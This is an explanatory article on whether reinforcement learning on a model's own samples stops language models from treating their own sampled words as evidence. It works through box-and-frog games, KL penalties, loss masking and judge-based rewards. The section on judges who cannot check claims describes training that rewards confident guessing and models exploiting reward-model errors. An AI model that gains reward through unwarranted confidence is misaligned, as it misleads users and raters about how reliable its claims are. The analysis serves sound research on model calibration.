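# Does on-policy reinforcement learning stop language models from treating their own text as evidence?

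## How a language model can take its own words as evidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. A program draws one token from those probabilities and adds it to the text before the model makes its next prediction. The model therefore reads its own output in the same way as text that other people wrote. Under some conditions, this causes an error in which the model's own guess raises the probability it gives to that guess being true.

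*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) opens with an imagined conversation. A customer asks a fast-food AI what is on the menu, and it answers cheeseburgers. The customer says the menu has tacos, and the AI agrees, but when asked again it answers cheeseburgers. The same thing happens after a second correction. Nobody told the AI about cheeseburgers; it sampled that first answer itself. Ortega and colleagues argue that the AI then uses the answer as if someone who had seen the menu had written it.

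A delusion, in this sense, is a model's unwarranted belief about a hidden fact, inferred from words the model sampled itself. "Belief" here means the probabilities that the model gives. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "delusion" more loosely, to cover false claims that a model holds with high certainty.

### Two boxes and a frog

Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with three variables. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, with P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2. Someone tells an expert the value of θ, and the expert opens the box with the prize, so the number of the opened box, a, equals θ. A record of many rounds lists a and what was inside the opened box, but leaves out θ. A model then learns to predict the record.

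As a predictor the model does well. Before the expert moves, it can only give even odds:

P(a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) + P(a = 1 | θ = 2) P(θ = 2) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Once the expert has opened box 1, Bayes' rule settles where the prize was:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

So P(prize | a = 1) = 1. This is correct, because in the record the expert never opens the wrong box.

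When the model chooses instead of the expert, it has no access to θ, so it samples a box from its own prediction, which gives each box probability 1/2. If it samples box 1, the input to the next prediction is "box 1", just as it was when the expert chose, so the output is again P(prize | a = 1) = 1. If it samples box 2, it also predicts a prize with probability 1. But whichever box it samples will contain a frog half the time.

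The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a): the agent sets the action, so the action says nothing about θ. The probability that the prize is in box 1 then stays where it was, and

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = P(prize | θ = 1, a = 1) × 1/2 + P(prize | θ = 2, a = 1) × 1/2 = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Causal inference has long distinguished conditioning on an event from intervening to bring it about. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a farmer's lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. A farmer who sees the sprinkler running for ten minutes learns something about the time of year, and so about the likely rain, but learns nothing about either by switching it on for ten minutes. Seeing it run is informative because conditioning treats the event as one that a hidden cause, here the season, helped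 to produce.

It is easy to find the term responsible. After the box is open and the model has seen the outcome o, the two ways of updating are (with ∝ for "proportional to"):

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have made this choice if θ were true. It belongs in the sum only when whoever made the choice knew θ. Otherwise, including it adds evidence about θ that the chooser never had. As Ortega and colleagues write, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

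The same error occurs when the expert is fallible. If the expert opens the right box nine times in ten, conditioning puts the chance of a prize at 0.9, while intervening still puts it at 0.5. In this game, the model's confidence in its own random guess equals how often the experts it learned from were right, so learning from better-informed experts makes the error larger.

The rule depends on which way causation runs. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice came first and determined what was in the boxes, it would be good evidence about their contents. Writing often works this way. A novelist who calls the heroine Anna makes it true that her name is Anna, and a model that has written the same sentence in a story is right to keep using the name. The problem arises only with facts that existed before the words and helped to cause them.

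### The same sum with words

In text, the author's knowledge takes the place of θ. It is a latent variable, a fact that shaped the text but does not appear in it. Tokens take the place of actions. Ortega and colleagues work through an exchange of four words in which the user supplies x1, the model writes x2, the user supplies x3, and the model must predict x4. Here θ stands for whatever the human writers knew, intended or felt that the page does not show. A model that has learned to predict human text carries on as though its belief about θ were

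P(θ | x1, x2, x3) ∝ P(x3 | θ, x1, x2) P(x2 | θ, x1) P(x1 | θ) P(θ)

But x2 came from the model, which had no access to θ. The belief ought to be

P(θ | x1, do(x2), x3) ∝ P(x3 | θ, x1, x2) P(x1 | θ) P(θ)

The factor P(x2 | θ, x1) has dropped out, just as P(a | θ) did. The word x2 remains in the term for x3 because the user was replying to it. Training fits a network's next-word probabilities directly. The inference about θ is implicit in predicting well, and the network doesn't write out these formulas.

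The extra factor can matter a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that burgers and tacos are equally likely, that restaurant staff in the training text name the menu correctly 95% of the time, and that a customer is four times as likely to insist on tacos when tacos is right as when burgers is. The AI has said burgers and the customer has said tacos. If the AI conditions on its own sentence, that sentence gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of burgers. The customer's objection divides those odds by 4, which leaves burgers with a probability of about 83%. If the AI treats its sentence as an intervention, only the customer's objection counts as evidence, and the probability of burgers is 20%.

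This explains why a model would stand by its first answer after a correction. It explains the loop in the dialogue less well, because once the AI has also written that tacos are on the menu, its two statements cancel out and the customer's statement should decide the answer. The dialogue is only an illustration, and a real model might return to cheeseburgers for more ordinary reasons, such as making poor use of the earlier conversation.

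The error has two steps. The forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes the first. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce recorded demonstrations. When the demonstrator knew more than the model does, the post argues, imitation is equivalent to guessing the missing fact and then acting with the confidence of someone who had observed it. A demonstrator who was simply better at mental arithmetic leaves the same gap. In the box game, the guess by itself is harmless, because an uninformed player can do no better than a coin toss. The delusion is the second step, when the model reads its guess back and updates on it. This step is possible because of the self-generated-evidence confound, in which a latent variable influenced the writers' words in the training data but does not influence the model's own words.

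### When the error vanishes, and why scale does not remove it

If the model can see θ, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. For example, once the model has been told where the prize is, its own choice of box gives it no further evidence about the location. The same is true when the model is asked who wrote a paper and the title page is in its context, or when it learned the answer well enough in training that it isn't guessing. Ortega and colleagues expect many domains to have observations rich enough that the model's own actions have a negligible effect on its beliefs.

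When θ is only partly known, the size of the error depends on what other evidence there is about it. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) describe human drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when it warns of ice. A self-driving car that learns from their driving, without the forecast, could conclude from its own high speed that the road is clear. If most of the evidence about ice comes from the road's behaviour rather than the drivers' choices, the car will drive similarly whether it conditions on its own actions or treats them as interventions. Vuorio and colleagues expect the delusion to be large when the expert's choices follow strictly from the latent variable and the world's responses are noisy. A language model answering a factual question is often worse placed than the car, because it gets no outside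 response until its answer is complete.

Neither more data nor a more expressive model removes the bias, as Ortega and colleagues state. P(prize | a) = 1 is true of the record, so a better predictor will only come closer to it. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have the same problem, because the sequences would still come from informed experts. The record has no round in which an uninformed player opened a box, so it does not show what happens when one does.

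The model also cannot distinguish observed symbols from self-produced ones using the text alone. To predict correctly, it would have to treat an observed symbol, x, and a self-produced one, do(x), as different symbols. Ortega and colleagues count 8 possible histories for three binary symbols, and 64 when each symbol may be either observed or self-produced. The speaker labels in chat formats help only if the training text under the model's name came from a writer who had no more information than the model, and usually it did not.

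The delusion differs from the drift that occurs when small errors lead a model into contexts unlike its training data, because Vuorio and colleagues note that this drift occurs even when there is no latent variable.

Ortega and colleagues offer a solution, counterfactual teaching, but it requires an expert who knows θ and can say at each step what they would have done in the learner's place. The people who wrote the web's text can't do this for a language model. Whether ordinary training solves the problem instead depends on the stage of training.

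### The stages of training, and whose text each one uses

Pretraining fits a network to predict the next token across a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues documents. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model outputs George W. Bush and then continues with governors, senators and dated news items. The people who wrote the pretraining text knew things that their pages do not state, so the confound enters at this stage.

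Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same objective to different text, so the model learns to predict example responses to questions and instructions. InstructGPT, the OpenAI recipe that ChatGPT built on, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, used about a million, mostly from other models.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response marked. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It measures the change in each probability from a reference model, which is the model as it was before DPO training. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the model being trained generates no responses during training.

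Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually does begin with a reward model: a network that learns from such comparisons to give any response a score. The language model then writes its own responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores each response as a whole, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity it maximises is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

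where x is the prompt, y the response, r the score, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model's output distribution, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a check, such as whether the answer matches the key or the code passes its tests. Tülu 3 used RLVR as a small final stage on about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it central to training R1, a reasoning model (one that writes a long chain of thought before it answers).

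For the question of self-generated evidence, the most important feature of a training stage is the source of its text. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by this source, treating the text so far as a state and the next token as an action. In off-policy learning, the training text comes from any source other than the current model, such as people, other models, stored preference pairs, or even an earlier version of the same model. In on-policy learning, the current model samples complete episodes, called rollouts, and learns from feedback on them. SFT is off-policy, and so is DPO in its common form. RLHF and RLVR are on-policy when the updates use fresh samples from the current model.

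### The claim

Off-policy training stages do not solve the problem in the box game. The model still learns from the choices of someone who could see more than it can, and it still has no record of what happens when it chooses for itself. Merely adding the model's own text to the training data would not help either. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output goes into a web corpus and the model learns from that corpus again, this will only confirm its delusions.

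Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, nonetheless argue that further training on a model's own outputs, including by RLHF, removes the error. Their evidence is a formal argument and experiments with small models on synthetic games, and they leave full-scale language models to later work. The two positions are compatible, because Douglas and colleagues are considering training data that includes the consequences of the model's outputs. A corpus containing only the sentence "the prize is in box 1" repeats the guess, whereas a rollout that goes on to show the frog, or a reward that falls when the guess is wrong, adds information about θ that the guess did not contain. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes the related argument that an overconfident agent earns less reward and so has an incentive to become calibrated.

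The claim to evaluate is that when a model is rewarded on its own samples, it stops treating its words as evidence and starts treating them as actions whose results raise or lower its reward.

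## What reward on a model's own samples guarantees

The argument for the claim relies on the fact that a model writes its rollouts without access to θ. The words in a record of such rollouts therefore give no information about θ beyond what the context already gives, and a short proof makes this precise.

### The policy cancels

Let h_t be everything in the context before step t, a_t what the model writes at that step, and o_t whatever comes back, such as a user's reply, a tool's output or a checker's verdict. The policy π is the model's set of probabilities for what to write next. The probability of a whole rollout, together with the hidden fact, is

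P(θ, a_1, o_1, …, a_T, o_T) = P(θ) ∏ π(a_t | h_t) P(o_t | θ, h_t, a_t)

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) uses this distribution, summed over θ, to describe agents that learn from their own play. θ appears in the terms for o_t, because the world's responses depend on the truth, but not in π.

Now apply Bayes' rule after t steps, with each product running over the steps so far:

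P(θ | h_{t+1}) = P(θ) ∏ π(a_k | h_k) P(o_k | θ, h_k, a_k) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) ∏ π(a_k | h_k) P(o_k | θ′, h_k, a_k)

The product of the π terms has the same value in the numerator and in every term of the sum below, so it cancels:

P(θ | h_{t+1}) = P(θ) ∏ P(o_k | θ, h_k, a_k) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) ∏ P(o_k | θ′, h_k, a_k)

This is the formula for intervening, so ordinary conditioning on the model's own rollouts gives the same answer as treating every past word as do(a). In an expert's record, the factor would be P(a_k | θ, h_k), which changes with θ and so cannot come outside the sum. When the model has named a box but received no response yet, the remaining product is empty and the posterior is P(θ), or 1/2.

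A predictor trained on such rollouts therefore learns to treat its actions as interventions, with no change to its objective. Douglas and colleagues show this for a single step. In the expert's record, the probability of outcome o after action a is Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) P(θ) × P(a | θ)/P(a). In the model's own record, the last ratio equals 1, so the expression reduces to the intervention formula, Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) P(θ). (An equation in their appendix shows that the new data are not confounded, although the sentence before it says they are.) Ortega and colleagues prove the result for whole sequences in their 2021 paper on delusions, assuming finitely many symbols and a network that can represent the solution.

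The cancellation requires only that the action be chosen without any information about θ beyond what h_t contains. The current model need not have chosen it, so the cancellation also holds for rollouts from an earlier version of the model and for actions chosen by coin flip.

### From beliefs to choices

Reinforcement learning adjusts choices and has no term that penalises a wrong prediction as such. To see what the proof implies for it, write the value of action a at history h as

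V(a | h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) × E[reward from here on | θ, h, a]

In this sum, P(θ | h) is the posterior on θ under the model's own rollouts, and the policy cancels out of it. A policy with the highest possible expected return must pick, at every history it reaches, an action with the highest value, assuming the best play afterwards. So it acts as if its past words were no evidence about θ. Those words still change its situation, because a model that has named box 1 now holds a possible bet on box 1 and not on box 2.

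This requires no addition to the algorithm. As Ortega and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning treats an action as an index that selects the distribution of the next outcome, not as a random variable with causes of its own, so the factor that produces the delusion never appears.

### What the proof assumes

The hidden fact θ must vary from episode to episode, independently of the policy. Douglas and colleagues note that the trainer does not need access to θ, but must be able to guarantee that it has been randomised, let the model act, and record what follows. If the prize were in box 1 in every training round, the model would learn to name box 1. Selecting which rounds to train on can also break the independence. If an engineer trains the model to predict only the rounds in which it found the prize, the confound returns, because every box named in those rounds holds a prize, as in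 the expert's record.

The reward must also depend on θ. A reward based on whether the box actually contains a frog meets this condition. If the reward instead comes from a judge who hasn't looked inside and gives higher marks to confident answers, maximising it teaches the model to be confident. The theorem covers only the maximisation of expected return, and adding a KL penalty changes that objective.

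The guarantee also requires coverage, meaning that the model must try the alternatives at each history often enough to learn from their rewards. The convergence theorem of Douglas and colleagues, for example, starts from a policy that gives every action some probability in every state. The 2019 recipe of Ortega and colleagues starts from a random policy and slowly makes it less random, which gives the network time to sample poor branches. Coverage is harder to achieve for language models because they start from imitation. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* shows theoretically that standard behaviour cloning can fail to cover even the demonstrator's own actions, and calls such coverage a minimal condition for effective fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

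Finally, the network must be able to represent the best policy, and training must find it. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the true optimum. Even if training does reach it, the guarantee covers only histories that the rollouts visit. On any other history, the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises. A prefill (text that someone places in the model's turn and that the model did not sample) can easily produce such a history.

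### Agents that learned only from their own play

Research on memory-based meta-learning has tested what this kind of training produces. A network with a memory plays many short episodes, each with its own hidden θ. Its weights stay fixed during an episode, so it can adapt only through what it remembers from that episode. In theory, a fully trained network will be Bayes-optimal, meaning it always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, given a correct prior and the evidence so far.

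Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked this on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the optimal solution. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were two-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two levers. The bandits matter more here because the network acts. For each 20-step episode, the researchers drew new payout parameters and hid them from the network, which they trained by reinforcement learning on its own choices. Across ten training runs per task, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal players.

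A player with the delusion would do badly at such a game. Ortega and colleagues simulated a version with five levers. The expert that the player imitates pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best lever pays out 75% of the time, and the others 25%. Suppose the player pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that lever 3 is the best, relative to any other lever, by 3, because a bad lever is three times as likely to lose. But the player also treats its own pull as the expert's, which multiplies those odds by 6, because the expert is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best. A losing pull therefore doubles the odds in favor of lever 3. In two of three simulated runs of 20 pulls, the player settled mostly on a wrong lever. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of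 all three runs.

The optimal player in a win-or-lose bandit has no such problem, because it only has to remember the number of wins and losses for each lever. It uses its own past choices only to assign each result to the right count. Mikulik and colleagues looked for these counts inside their networks by learning maps in both directions between the network's memory and the optimal player's. The optimal player could reproduce the network's outputs closely. The reverse map worked less well, and they suspect that the networks keep distinctions the task does not need, such as the order in which results arrived.

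These results are good evidence about which policy the training favours, but weaker evidence that a pretrained language model would reach it. The networks began with random weights and had never imitated an informed expert, so they had no delusion to unlearn. A pretrained language model does have one, and must unlearn it to reach the same policy. The tasks were also small, and Mikulik and colleagues warn that in more complex cases the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may fail to find it. When they replaced the network's memory with a window of recent steps, short windows hurt performance badly. Widening the window to the full episode almost restored performance on some tasks, but on others performance levelled off.

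### A bet that exposes the belief, and one that does not

This version of the two-box example adds a decision. The model names a box at random, then either bets that the prize is inside or passes. Passing earns 0. A bet earns +1 if the box holds the prize and −3 if it holds the frog.

A deluded model gives its named box probability 1, expects to earn +1, and bets. What it actually earns on average is

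1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−3) = −1

Passing earns more reward, so training the model on its own rewarded samples makes it more likely to pass. A model that treats its own choice as an intervention would have passed even before this training.

Now change the loss to −0.5. The average bet earns

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−0.5) = +0.25

The sound model estimates an expected gain of 0.25 from betting and the deluded model estimates 1, so both bet. They take the same actions and collect the same rewards, so no amount of training on this game can separate them.

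If a correct bet earns g and a wrong one loses l, betting is worthwhile when the probability of being right exceeds the break-even threshold, l/(g + l). That threshold is 0.75 in the first game and about 0.33 in the second. Reward corrects the model only when the threshold lies between the true probability, 0.5, and the deluded one, 1. Even then, it corrects the belief only as far as the threshold. In the first game, a model that gives its named box a probability of 0.74 declines to bet and earns as much as a model that gives it the true probability of 0.5.

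Reward corrects only beliefs that change a rewarded decision. The measure Mikulik and colleagues used for their bandits has the same limit. A bandit can have several optimal policies, so they compared rewards rather than choices, and this comparison misses differences that don't affect reward. The limit matters less in a 20-step bandit, because a false belief about a lever has many chances to cause a losing pull. When a model answers one question and stops, a false belief has far fewer chances to lower its reward.

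A trainer can make the reward depend on more of the model's beliefs. One option is to vary the stakes between rounds and show them to the model, so that it needs an accurate enough probability to choose correctly at every threshold. Another option is to have the model state a probability q that its box holds the prize, and penalize it by the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 for a prize, 0 for a frog). If the two are equally likely, the average penalty is 0.5 for stating 1 and 0.25 for stating 0.5, which is the minimum. This determines the best number to state, but it does not guarantee that the model uses the same number when it writes the rest of its answer.

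Attitude to risk also affects the comparison. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents are risk-neutral, since they respond only to the expected return. With a loss of −0.5, a sufficiently risk-averse player who knew the odds were even would pass, while a deluded player would see no risk and bet. Training for risk aversion could therefore expose a delusion that ordinary reward does not correct.

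The starting policy determines how quickly even a well-chosen bet teaches its lesson. Let p be the probability that the model bets, computed in the usual way from a score z by p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the expected return with respect to z is

p(1 − p) × (value of betting − value of passing)

In the first game the last factor is −1, so the slope is −0.25 when p = 0.5. When p = 0.999 it is about −0.001, roughly 250 times weaker. At p = 1 it is zero, because a model that never passes has no samples showing that passing is better. Experts who can see the prize have no reason to pass, so a model that imitated them would start close to p = 1, and the data that creates the delusion would also make it slow to correct.

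### When a model's own words are evidence

So far the model has had no information about θ. A real language model often has some, because its weights store a great deal of what it read in training. If someone asks it who wrote a well-known paper, the name it writes is more likely to be right than a random guess, and a reader who knew how often the model gets such questions right would learn something from the name. The name can sometimes be evidence for the model in the same way.

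Suppose a model works out 37 × 43 in a chain of thought and answers 1,591. The system then drops the chain of thought from the context, and the user asks whether the result is above 1,500. The number 1,591 may now be the only record of that work in the context. A model that treated it strictly as do(1,591), a string that provides no evidence about the true product, would have to do the multiplication again.

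The cancellation fails here because the model chose its words using something that is no longer in h. Call that something k: the knowledge or intermediate result that the model had when it answered. The correct update is now

P(θ | h, a) ∝ P(θ | h) m(a | θ, h)

where m(a | θ, h) is the probability that this model, with whatever k it would have had, would write a when θ is true. If the model was guessing blindly, m is the same for every θ and drops out, which gives back the intervention formula. Plain imitation goes wrong by putting the authors' reliability in the place of m.

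In the earlier burger example, the probability of burgers after the customer's objection was 83% under conditioning and 20% under intervening. Suppose the model has seen some of the chain's menus, names whichever item it finds more likely, and is right 70% of the time. Its own sentence then gives odds of 7 to 3 for burgers. The objection, which favors tacos four to one, changes those odds to 7 to 12, so the probability of burgers is about 37%.

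Random sampling makes a model's text a less reliable record of what the model knew. If a well-calibrated model is 70% sure of one of two possible answers, it will be right 70% of the time if it always gives that answer, but only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time if it samples in proportion to its belief.

Counting the same knowledge twice is also a delusion, even when the model doesn't attribute its text to a better-informed stranger. If the model can still retrieve k, from its weights or from reasoning left in the context, its answer adds nothing to k and the factor cancels as before. If a model is 70% sure of a statement and then treats having made it as independent support of the same strength, it squares its odds of 7 to 3 and becomes about 84% sure.

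The error can also make a model too doubtful. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* points out that a model that knows more than the human it imitates will gather information and then discard it, so its decision is no better than the human's. Similarly, a model that gets 99% of some class of sums right would doubt its own answer too much if it read that answer as coming from the people in its training data, who got 80% right.

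So a model should read its own text as a record of what it knew, not of what an informed stranger would have known. By the same argument, training on the model's own samples pushes it towards this target. Across rollouts where the model saw a certain kind of question and gave a certain kind of answer, the answer is right some fraction of the time, and the return-maximising policy bets according to that fraction. The blind guess in the box game is the special case where the fraction equals chance. To apply different standards to its own text and other people's, the model must also be able to tell them apart. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) offers some evidence that post-trained models can do this.

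This makes it harder to detect a delusion from behaviour. Suppose a correct bet earns +1 and a wrong one −2, so betting is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above about 0.67. A model that is right 70% of the time gains an average of 0.1 per bet and should bet on its own answer. A model that was guessing between two boxes loses an average of 0.5 per bet and should pass. An observer therefore can't tell whether a model's confidence in its own words is a fault without first measuring how often the model is right.

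## Where RLHF and reasoning training fall short of the guarantee

The guarantee applies to a model that maximises expected return across every history that matters, with a reward that depends on the truth. RLHF and RLVR breach these conditions in several ways, most of which leave room for residual delusion, the part of the error that survives post-training. The effect of the KL penalty is the easiest to calculate.

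### What the KL penalty preserves

Write π0 for the reference model, and r(a) for the average reward of action a at history h, taken over everything the model cannot see. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a | h) r(a) − β Σ π(a | h) log [π(a | h) / π0(a | h)]

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the best policy for whole texts. For a single decision it is

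π*(a | h) = π0(a | h) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log [π*(a | h)/π0(a | h)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the π0 terms and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the maximum. For a choice between betting and passing, the formula becomes

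π*(bet)/π*(pass) = π0(bet)/π0(pass) × exp([r(bet) − r(pass)]/β)

A bet on a randomly named box loses 1 on average, while passing earns 0. If the reference model bets 95% of the time, its odds of betting are 19 to 1. At β = 1 the exponential is about 0.37, which lowers the odds to 7 to 1, so the fully trained model still bets about 87% of the time. At β = 0.1 it bets less than 0.1% of the time. Without the penalty, the best policy never bets.

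The penalty can therefore preserve errors that reduce reward only slightly. In this example, the trained model bets less than half the time only if betting reduces reward by more than β ln 19, or about 2.9β. That threshold is 0.12 at β = 0.04, a setting that *PrAg-PO* (2026) tested on mathematical reasoning, and 0.003 at β = 0.001, which *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) tried in a medical pilot. (These figures assume that the algorithm does not rescale rewards, though many do.) A wrong final answer that loses a full point exceeds both thresholds, but one overconfident sentence in an otherwise good reply may not. If two continuations earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, including any shift caused by treating that model's own guess as evidence.

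Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. In their setting, the reward is a fixed function of the text. In the box game, the reward also depends on θ, and it must be averaged over θ before taking the exponential, because the model cannot choose where the prize is. Averaging exp(r/β) instead would amount to assuming that the model could bring about a lucky win. With +1 for a prize and −3 for a frog, the average of exp(r/β) is 1.38 at β = 1, which would raise the betting rate from 95% to 96%.

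### Which recipes keep the penalty

RLHF normally includes the penalty, but recipes for reasoning and agent training differ. Many use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds a KL term to the GRPO loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also includes one, but varies its strength by domain and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on Cursor's coding model, describes a KL term too, as do *Agents-K1* (2026) and *One to More, More to One* (2026).

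*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) leaves the penalty out and says that recent large open systems have converged on doing the same, though DeepSeek's open model is an exception. *CWM* (2025), on a model for code, reports that the penalty was unnecessary once a change to the algorithm's clipping kept outputs varied. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because the model and its reference did not both fit in GPU memory. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty's weight, β, to 0 because an anchor to the starting model would work against behaviours that model rarely produces, such as stopping its reasoning early. Declining to bet on its own guess is another behaviour that a starting model rarely produces.

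A positive β does not guarantee that training reaches the optimum derived above. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's usual way of adding the penalty produces biased gradients, so it does not optimise the intended objective. Another common estimate of the KL divergence has an average gradient of zero when placed in the loss, so on average it does not pull the model towards the reference model.

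Setting β to 0 does not make a model independent of its starting point either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at the same KL distance. A model that training has changed only slightly will keep most of its habits, whatever kept the change small. *HuatuoGPT-3* treats a very low starting probability as a separate obstacle to learning, one that KL regularisation does not directly solve.

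Removing the penalty can also weaken coverage, the condition that the model keeps trying alternatives. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that output diversity declines continuously without it, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent the ideal policy, a small β drives it towards a narrow set of outputs. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term got worse during training when reward came only at the end, although those models started from random weights and the penalty tied them to the policy that had produced the samples. *PrAg-PO* shows a drawback of keeping the penalty. At β = 0.04, the collapse came later, but the model stayed close to its base and scored lower.

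### Predictions that the loss leaves out

In an agent's rollout, the model's text alternates with text from users and tools. Trainers usually compute the loss only on the model's text, a practice called masking. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026), a study of advertising agents, describes this as standard practice for supervised training on tool use. Its loss covers reasoning, tool calls and final responses, but not text from the system, user or tools. *One to More, More to One* also excludes tool outputs from its reinforcement learning loss.

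The mathematics of reinforcement learning explains why. Of the terms in a rollout's probability, only π(a_t | h_t) depends on the model's weights, so the gradient of the expected return is

E[Σ A_t ∇ log π(a_t | h_t)]

where A_t, the advantage, measures how much better the result was than a baseline. The terms for the world's responses, o_t, have gone. Reward can therefore teach the model to pass on the bet while it still predicts, with near certainty, that the box it named holds the prize.

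Ortega and colleagues' scheme trains the model on both its actions and the world's responses. Its "factual teaching" applies an ordinary prediction loss to the responses. They add that the loss on actions might be enough to learn a policy, with the prediction loss as a useful extra. But training on actions alone leaves the model's predictions uncorrected, and Douglas and colleagues measured delusion by the probability their model gave to an observation that a lock had opened. They retrained the model on trajectories that included the outcome, and masking the outcome from the loss would have removed that part of the training.

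Simply removing the mask from outcome words during reinforcement learning would make things worse. If a trainer multiplied their loss by the advantage, training would make "prize" more likely after a win and "frog" less likely after a loss, so the model would learn to expect success. The correction requires a plain prediction loss that gives wins and losses equal weight.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain. The same weights produce the model's actions and its predictions of other speakers, so correcting the actions may also correct the predictions, but the objective does not require it. A false expectation also lowers reward if it changes what the model does, for example by leading it to skip a check. Trainers mask outside text in both RLHF and RLVR, but the effect should be largest in long agent episodes, where replies arrive between the model's actions.

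### Rewards from a judge who cannot check

The reward in RLHF reflects human preferences, and people can favour true claims over false ones only if they can tell them apart. Suppose a model's confident claims are right half the time. A claim that the rater accepts earns +1, a false claim that the rater catches earns −3, and declining to answer earns 0. If the rater accepts every true claim and catches a fraction c of the false ones, confidence earns on average

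1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × [(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−3)] = 1 − 2c

The reward therefore favours confidence unless the rater catches more than half of the false claims. At c = 0.2, confidence earns +0.6, and training on the model's own samples makes it more confident. This happens even when the optimisation works correctly, because the reward depends too weakly on θ.

Korbak and colleagues warn that a reward model is always a proxy, and that language models can exploit its errors. In the figures they collect, annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time in one RLHF project and 72% in another, and with researchers 77% and 63% of the time. These figures show that ratings are noisy, but not that raters reward confidence. Noise unrelated to confidence would only shrink the difference in reward between a warranted claim and a guess, leaving the KL penalty with more influence. A preference for confident answers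 could give the guess the higher reward, and such a preference is plausible when raters cannot check a claim.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* replaces the general-purpose judge with a reward model that uses a separate rubric for each prompt. This should help where the rubric covers the facts in question, but the language model can still add a guessed detail that the rubric does not mention.

RLVR uses a more reliable check but often doesn't penalize overconfidence. In Shah and colleagues' example, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer earns the same reward as no answer, so the break-even threshold, l/(g + l), is 0. The best policy always answers, however unsure it is, and a deluded model and a sound one get the same reward. The reward also doesn't depend on how sure the model sounded, or on any claims it made along the way that did not affect the final answer.

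### Episodes that end before anyone replies

Korbak and colleagues argue that the notion of state doesn't apply to language models, so the reinforcement learning objective reduces to finding the sequence with the highest reward. Their description fits episodes with one prompt and one response, such as a rated answer in RLHF or a mathematics problem in RLVR. In these episodes, the model makes a claim, continues writing and stops, and it receives nothing from outside until the reward.

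In single-turn training, the reward may still depend on whether the claim was true, so the model can learn to guess less or to hedge later in the same response. Such training cannot directly teach the model how to weigh a reply. In the fast-food example, it never includes a conversation in which the customer objects, so the model may still give its first answer too much weight when that happens.

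Agent training supplies some of the missing replies. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists about 85,000 agent tasks, mostly web search and coding, and *CWM* also trains on episodes with several turns. When a search result contradicts what the model wrote, or a test fails, the model has to continue with its mistake still in the context. This feedback is much closer to what the theory requires.

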